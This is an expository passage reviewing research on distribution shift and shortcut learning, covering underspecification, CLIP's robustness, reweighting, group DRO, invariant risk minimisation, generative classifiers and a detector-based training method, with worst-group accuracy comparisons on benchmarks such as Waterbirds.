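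D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best predictor for the training distribution has to use the unstable feature. The failure on Coloured MNIST is structural because ignoring colour lowers training accuracy. Networks trained in the same way should all fail alike if the failure is structural, but should differ if the procedure is underspecified.

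D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other arbitrary choices. They did this with production-grade systems for photographs, medical images, language and health records. In every application, they found networks that performed equally well on held-out data but differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour under specific changes. Teney and colleagues cite a similar result for language inference, where copies of BERT trained with different seeds scored about the same on MultiNLI but very differently on HANS.

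Random seeds explain only part of the variation on Camelyon17. Miller and colleagues still found large differences between types of model after averaging ten runs of each. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation but didn't remove it. They suspect that similarity between images from the same slide also contributes, because it lowers the effective size of the test set. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, near-copies in the test set increased the variation much more than near-copies in the training set did.

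If some of the predictors that underspecification leaves tied on in-distribution accuracy are robust, choosing one of them need not lower that accuracy, as it must when out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. But identifying a robust predictor takes more information than in-distribution accuracy provides, for example results from testing the candidates on the kind of change that users will meet.

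### CLIP and the role of the training data

CLIP suggests that minimising an average loss does not make brittleness inevitable. OpenAI trained this 2021 model on images and captions from the web. For each batch, the loss measures how poorly the model matches each image to its own caption and each caption to its own image, and training lowers the average over batches. To classify photographs without further training (zero-shot classification), one describes each class in words and uses CLIP's vectors for the descriptions as last-layer weights.

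CLIP lost far less accuracy on several shifted versions of ImageNet than networks with similar accuracy on ImageNet itself. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) credits CLIP with showing that human-level robustness to such shifts is possible given enough data. Other methods that combine images and text also did well.

CLIP differed from earlier networks in its loss, its use of captions and its training images, so its success did not show which difference mattered. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) varied these factors separately and ruled out the loss, the use of language and the size of the training set as main causes of its robustness. Switching from ImageNet photographs to YFCC, a more varied collection from Flickr, changed robustness substantially. Captions still helped indirectly, because they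 make it easy to assemble a large and varied training set.

Varied data might help only because a web-scale collection contains pictures much like those in the test sets, in which case the tests no longer measure performance under shift. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing every training image that was more similar to the test images than ImageNet's own training images are. Models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy and were still far more robust than ImageNet networks with the same ordinary accuracy, so near-copies of test images cannot explain the benefit of varied data.

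*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested the effect of leaving a whole style of image out of the training data. It sorted a large web collection into about 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions, such as drawings and paintings. CLIP models trained only on the photographs did much worse on renditions than models trained on equally large random samples, of which roughly 8% to 14% were renditions. The gap appeared at every scale tested. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because removing only the drawings closest to the test set leaves many others for a network to learn from. Much of CLIP's success on drawings was therefore closer to in-distribution accuracy than it had seemed.

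Part of CLIP's advantage may also come from never having been trained on the reference dataset. Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without training them on CIFAR-10 images. These networks were also above the usual line, losing less accuracy on the rebuilt test set. Two CLIP models were only slightly above the line there, so CLIP was not exceptionally robust on every shift. Andreassen and colleagues, whose work Miller and colleagues describe, found that pretrained models gain accuracy but lose effective robustness as they train further on the target task.

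This evidence counts against blaming the average loss alone, since CLIP also minimises an average loss, but over different training data. It fits the earlier analysis of what ERM learns. If cows appear in fields, on beaches, in cartoons and in snow, the background is less predictive of the label, and more of the test images lie within the range of the training data. The training distribution has grown to include more of what the tests contain, but the i.i.d. assumption is still necessary.

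### Newer models and newer tests

ObjectNet and WILDS are now difficult to use as tests of distribution shift for the largest models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested zero-shot vision-language models on five of their datasets and no longer found negative correlations between accuracy on the original and shifted data. Even on subsets chosen to produce negative correlations, the values ranged from $0.62$ to $1.00$. The team warns against taking this as proof of robustness. The models had not trained specifically on the usual training sets, so the original and shifted data may both have been new to them, or both may have been in their training data, since the datasets are public. In either case, the results would not show how well the models handle a move from familiar to unfamiliar data.

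The gap between artificial and natural tests has also persisted through several generations of methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites WILDS as evidence that methods can excel on synthetic tasks and still lose a lot of accuracy on natural shifts. It also adds tests with corrupted or missing inputs for models that combine several kinds of data.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduced a harder test for models that answer questions about images, covering many kinds of spurious correlation instead of one or two known in advance. The best large vision-language model scored 37.9% in June 2025, though stronger models have appeared since. The benchmark concentrates on situations where shortcuts mislead, but the score shows that training on web-scale data had not removed the problem by then.

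## Training methods meant to do better than empirical risk minimisation

If the ERM objective makes networks brittle, a different objective should make them less brittle on the same data. Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives. Most also use information that ERM does not use, such as a label for each image's background, so a gain may come from that information rather than from the objective.

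### Why the effect of reweighting fades

Reweighting keeps ERM's average but multiplies each example's loss by a weight. Choosing the weights requires knowing how the frequencies of different kinds of examples will change, or at least which group each example belongs to. With the right weights and enough overlap between the training and test distributions, the expected weighted loss equals the test risk. However, large networks often learn nearly the same classifier whatever the weights.

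In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, most class weights no longer had a visible effect. When they took a majority vote over nine random seeds for each weighting, 82% of the weightings gave the same answer for a typical test image. Networks with the same class weights but different seeds agreed 78% of the time. The effect of weighting also faded in BERT when they trained it to recognise paraphrases.

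On separable data, a small increase in an example's margin cancels its importance weight. For a weight of 256, an increase of about 5.5 is enough, because $256\,e^{-m} \approx e^{-(m - 5.5)}$. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account based on the max-margin bias of gradient descent.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training. For a linear model with squared loss, each step of gradient descent is

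$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\,\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)\,x_i,$$

where $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ at step $t$. Whatever the weights, the step is a combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination, added to the starting point, fits every label. Every weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore ends at the same model as ERM. The proof for very wide networks requires the weights to settle at positive values. It also approximates the network by a linear model on fixed features, so it does not rule out that weights affect which features an ordinary network learns.

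Weights can still help a network that stops training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of digit, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Under ERM, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, but needed 183 steps to separate the two rare ones. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the square root of the class size, so ERM learns to separate the common digits about 3.2 times as fast. Weights proportional to one over the square root of the class size remove the delay, but the final solution is the same. (The experiment concerns rare classes, not rare combinations of class and background.)

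In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty on the network's weights also restored part of the effect of weighting the examples, as did batch normalisation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton find the role of the penalty unsatisfactory, because the correction for a shift then depends on a setting that has no obvious connection to the shift. A network that fits every example minimises both the weighted and the unweighted loss, so changing the example weights cannot repair a fault in how the optimiser chooses among the minimisers.

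### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the group where the model does worst:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_g\, \hat{R}_g(\theta),$$

where $\hat{R}_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$. It needs a group label for every training example. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Group DRO is therefore a form of reweighting, and the theorems of Zhai and colleagues cover it.

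The Waterbirds results from 2019 show how much depends on whether the network fits all its training data:

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

With standard regularisation, ERM and group DRO both fit every group in the training data. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods' test results as similar, which is true of CelebA, where both scored 41.1%, but less so of Waterbirds, where group DRO was 17 points ahead. With a penalty 10,000 times the usual one, the networks could not fit everything, and the choice of objective clearly mattered. ERM lost accuracy on the rare group, whose 56 images hardly affect the average loss, while group DRO did not,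 because it minimises the loss on the worst group.

On Waterbirds, most of group DRO's improvement over ERM comes from group labels and regularisation rather than from minimising the maximum group loss. Sampling all groups equally often uses the same labels but still minimises an average. After full tuning, it scored 88.0%, compared with 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO. Minimising the maximum mattered more on MultiNLI, where equal sampling scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling does not account for how hard each group is to fit, and it seems to have overemphasised the rare group in MultiNLI.

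Small groups are also easier to overfit. Under the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data in the smallest Waterbirds group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. Some of the failure on rare groups therefore comes from overfitting to a few dozen images, which could happen without a shortcut.

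The refitting results suggest that group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds comes mainly from a better last layer.

Group DRO does not protect a group that nobody has labelled. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that any division of the population contains at least one group whose omission means that either ERM is already optimal for the worst of the remaining groups, or some group DRO solution has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group. The result does not imply that every omitted group does worse than under ERM.

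MARLA needs no group labels. It keeps the representation of an ERM-trained network fixed and gives more weight to held-out examples for which the network assigns the correct label a low probability. It then finds the few directions in which the representations of these examples vary most, and corrects the last layer only along those directions. Without group labels, MARLA had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets in a comparison with other methods. Its gains over ERM on the two clinical datasets were modest, at 0.9 points for heart patients and 6.1 points for intensive-care patients. All of these gains come from changing the last layer.

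### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does not need to know what the shortcut is. It needs training data from several environments, such as hospitals or years, and a record of which example came from which. Arjovsky and colleagues defined the objective in 2019 as

$$\min_{\phi,\, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde{w}} R_e(\tilde{w} \circ \phi) \ \text{ for every environment } e.$$

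The constraint admits only representations $\phi$ for which a single last layer $w$ is the best choice in all environments.

Coloured MNIST shows how this constraint excludes a shortcut. The best weight on colour is 1.39 in the training environment where colour matches the label 80% of the time and 2.20 in the one where it matches 90% of the time, while the best weight on the digit is 1.10 in both. The constraint therefore rules out a representation that includes colour but allows one that contains only the digit. ERM's objective was at fault in this case. In the original experiment, ERM scored 17.1% on the test set, compared with 66.9% for IRM.

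Two environments are enough when there is one shortcut, but not when there are many. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) that, in a linear model, IRM can fail unless the training environments outnumber the dimensions of the unstable features. Suppose that colour and brightness both predict the label, each with normal noise of variance 1. Their average strengths vary:

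| | Colour | Brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Environment 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Environment 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

With only the first two environments, the sum of colour and brightness appears perfectly stable. A representation that contains both the sum and the stable feature satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the stable feature alone, so IRM selects it. The classifier then fails if both shortcuts reverse after deployment. Adding the third environment shows that the sum is unstable, and no other combination of the two shortcuts has the same nonzero strength in all three. For non-linear models, the same paper shows that a representation can come very close to satisfying IRM's criterion in training and still behave like ERM's solution on sufficiently different test data.

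IRM also does well on text under conditions that suit it. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, created shortcuts in three ways. In the first design, the label determined which extra word they inserted into the text. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the third, they selected the examples so that some existing property of the text agreed with the label. The shortcut was always stronger in one training environment than in the other, and the test data reversed it. The table gives test accuracy for ERM and then for IRM:

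| Source of the shortcut | Is a book review helpful? | Topic of a news article | Thriller or romance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label determines the word | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection of examples | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better than ERM in all nine cases, but its in-distribution accuracy was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower. Both methods trained only a last layer on the frozen representation of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. The stable features must therefore have been present in the representation, and ERM's last layer gave them too little weight. The experiment does not show how IRM would affect a representation it could train.

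IRM also depends on how the environments differ. If the shortcut is equally strong in all of them, IRM can't detect it and behaves like ERM. A 2021 study by Dranker and colleagues, cited by Grunenwald and colleagues, found little benefit from IRM when the environments were the natural genres of MultiNLI, such as fiction and telephone conversations, and more when the researchers built environments with different amounts of a known bias.

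A shortcut that carries real meaning is harder to remove without losing accuracy on unaltered data. In another experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues added the names of two actors to film reviews, one mostly to positive reviews and the other mostly to negative ones. A strong IRM penalty raised accuracy on reviews with the misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%.

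### Why carefully tuned ERM often does as well

The best-known comparison is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). Earlier papers had tuned their methods in different ways and often compared them with a weakly tuned ERM. DomainBed gave every method the same networks, data and search over settings. On average over seven datasets, no specialised method beat ERM by more than about one percentage point.

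Part of the explanation is how settings are chosen. On Coloured MNIST, a network that relies on colour scores 85% on held-out data from the training environments, while one that relies on digit shape scores at most 75%. Selecting networks by this accuracy therefore discards the successful IRM runs. A method that lowers training accuracy by design needs a selection rule that does not reject the networks it is meant to produce, and such a rule requires knowledge of the shift.

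Another explanation depends on how the shortcut arises. Ahuja's *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares how many examples ERM and IRM need. If the stable feature fully determines the label and the shortcut comes only from the selection of examples, both methods reach the ideal predictor, and IRM needs at least as many examples as ERM. If the shortcut comes from a hidden common cause or is an effect of the label, only IRM reaches it. The result for selection assumes that the label can be determined with certainty, which a linear classifier on frozen features probably cannot do for a film's genre given its plot description. ERM's score of only 20.9% on film genres under selection in the text experiments therefore does not necessarily contradict that result.

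Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, argue that label noise makes a classifier more likely to rely on a shortcut, such as an image's background. Suppose the background matches the true class in 950 of 1,000 images. With correct labels, a classifier that uses shape has nothing to memorise, while one that uses the background has to memorise 50 exceptions. If a random quarter of the labels are wrong, the shape classifier has to memorise 250 images and the background classifier 275, so the difference falls from 50 images to 25. In general the difference is $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ images, where $n$ is the number of images, $\gamma$ is how often the background matches the true class and $\eta$ is the share of wrong labels. They prove that the shortcut solution has the smaller norm, and so gradient descent tends towards it, when this difference times the norm added by memorising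 each image is less than the reduction in norm from using the simpler feature.

In Qiao and Low's synthetic experiments, IRM and group DRO were more robust to label noise than ERM. But when they added label noise to real datasets, they found no clear advantage for these methods, so clean labels cannot fully explain ERM's good results on benchmarks. Qiao and Low suspect that shortcuts harm ERM less on real data than in theory. This fits the finding that relying on shortcuts still improves scores on most leading benchmarks.

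Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that ERM itself approaches an invariant predictor when the training environments differ widely. Their regression experiment resembles the earlier example of liver damage and blood tests. Suppose the unexplained part of the damage has variance 1 and the noise in the blood test has variance 1, 2 and 3 in three clinics. Least squares on the pooled data gives the blood test a weight of $1/(1+2) \approx 0.33$, where 2 is the average noise variance. With thirty clinics and variances from 1 to 30, the average is 15.5 and the weight falls to 0.06.

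But thirty identical clinics with a noise variance of 15.5 would also give the unstable feature a weight of 0.06, because the weight depends on how noisy that feature is on average, not on how much the clinics differ. The same applies to Zheng and Teng's version of Coloured MNIST. In the environments with the larger shift, colour matches the label 90% and 50% of the time, or 70% in the pooled data. Colour is then a weaker cue than the digit, so minimising the pooled error favours the digit. Zheng and Teng used only synthetic data, and these two experiments support the narrower conclusion that varied environments help ERM when they weaken the shortcut in the pooled data. Broad pretraining data may help in the same way.

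### Modelling the whole input

An ordinary classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$ and can ignore any part of the input that it does not need. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, which describes what the inputs in each class look like, and predicts the class with the largest $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. It needs only the pooled data and class labels. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) used diffusion models for images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image, and the predicted class is the one whose label helps the model do this most accurately. For text, they put a class marker at the start and chose the class whose marker made the remaining words most probable.

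| | ERM, in-distribution | Generative, in-distribution | ERM, under shift | Generative, under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (worst group) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (worst group) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tumours at a new hospital | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images from later years (worst region) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments (worst group) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

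The image models had 395 million parameters, against 26 million for an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, but enlarging the ordinary classifier did not help on Waterbirds. The toxic-comment experiment is a cleaner comparison because it used identical architectures. Predicting the class from the text gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%, and predicting the text from the class gave 61.4%. Training the classifier to predict the text as well, but without being given the class, gave 35.4%, so learning to model text was not enough by itself.

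Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training signal. Once an ordinary classifier has learned the shortcut, it has almost no loss left on most examples, as in gradient starvation. A generative model can always improve its description of an input, so it keeps learning from those examples. In the toxic-comment data, the ordinary classifier's gradients on the majority group soon vanished, while the generative model's grew slightly.

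Linear discriminant analysis is a simple example of which features such a model favours. It fits a normal distribution to each class, with the same covariance for both. Suppose a stable feature has mean $\pm 1$ and standard deviation 0.15, and a shortcut takes the values $\pm B$ and matches the label 90% of the time. In a large sample, the stable feature contributes about $1/0.15^2 \approx 44$ to the score and the shortcut about $0.8/0.36 \approx 2.2$. The size $B$ cancels, so magnifying the shortcut doesn't increase its contribution, whereas a max-margin classifier favours large features. If the stable feature's standard deviation rises to 0.6, its contribution falls to 2.8, only slightly more than the shortcut's. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the generative method did worse than logistic regression at that noise level, both in-distribution and under shift.

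Generative training still minimises an average loss over the sample, since maximum likelihood is an instance of ERM in Vapnik's sense. Its success therefore suggests that brittleness comes from what the model has to predict, and from how gradient descent behaves once the prediction becomes easy, rather than from averaging the loss. Generative training also cannot fix the problem in Coloured MNIST, because by Bayes' rule a perfect model of $p(x \mid y)$ gives exactly the $p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$ that relies on colour. A diffusion classifier also has to run many times for every class, which Li and colleagues consider too computationally demanding to be practical.

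### Making the training data look i.i.d.

Data often arrive in a meaningful order, which standard training destroys by shuffling. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) trains a representation to predict the labels and to make the data look i.i.d. to a detector of distribution shift. The only extra information it needs is the order of the data.

The detector measures how far each new representation lies from its nearest neighbour among the earlier ones, and ranks this distance against the nearest-neighbour distances of the earlier representations. If the data are i.i.d., the ranks are uniformly distributed, and nobody can expect to make money by betting that they aren't. The detector places such bets, and its winnings grow when the distribution changes. The training objective adds these winnings to the average loss as a penalty. A variant runs the detector on each class separately,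 for cases where a class changes in appearance over time.

On a version of Coloured MNIST in which colour matches the label 90% of the time in the first half of the data and 60% in the second, Majumdar reports accuracy similar to IRM's, although IRM was given the point at which the change happened. Over the whole sequence, colour and digit each match the label 75% of the time, so predicting from colour gives no lower average loss than predicting from the digit. The ERM network still relied almost exclusively on colour, probably because colour was much easier to learn from only 2,000 training images, not because the objective rewarded it over the digit.

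The method seems sensitive to its settings. In the main experiment on a two-dimensional example, accuracy came close to the 75% ceiling. In a separate sweep, average test accuracy ranged from 51% to 72%, with 63% at the main experiment's settings. Majumdar also names conditions under which the principle itself fails. The training data may not vary in the way that later matters, as when a robot sees tables in different blues and greens and then encounters a red one. The detector may be too weak to pick up a change. And sometimes no useful representation can hide the shift. For example, if an illness becomes more common over time, any representation that predicts it well will change too.

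### Scores on Waterbirds

Several of these methods have Waterbirds scores, but ERM's score varies so much between studies that only comparisons within a study mean much. In another study, *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) train one network to classify the bird and another to classify the background. For each network, they compute a heat map of the image regions it uses, and they penalise overlap between the two maps. The method requires a background label for every training image.

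| Study | Method | Information beyond the pooled data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, pretrained network | ERM | none in training | 63.7% |
| | Equal sampling of groups | group labels | 88.0% |
| | Group DRO | group labels | 91.4% |
| Medina and colleagues, pretrained network | ERM | none in training | 23.7% |
| | IRM | environment labels | 84.4% |
| | Group DRO | group labels | 86.0% |
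| | eX2L, best version | group labels | 87.5% |
| Li and colleagues, no pretraining | ERM | none | 32.2% |
| | Retraining with extra copies of misclassified images | none | 32.9% |
| | Generative classifier | none | 79.4% |

Medina and colleagues rearranged the data into environments with different group proportions, and their ERM score had a standard deviation of 21 points. ERM sampled its training images at random, while the other methods drew equally from every environment or every group. Drawing equally from every group by itself removes the correlation between bird and background, so the gap of more than 60 points overstates what the new objectives contribute. eX2L's objective may likewise not account for all of its gain on Coloured MNIST, where its worst-group accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 25.1% for ERM. A digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a penalty on overlapping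 regions should have trouble separating them.

On Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of dogs against different backgrounds, the ranking of the methods depended on how hard the shift was. IRM's worst-group accuracy was 86.2% on the easy version, slightly above ERM's 84.1%. On the hard version, IRM fell to 35.2%, while ERM scored 54.9% and eX2L 66.3%.
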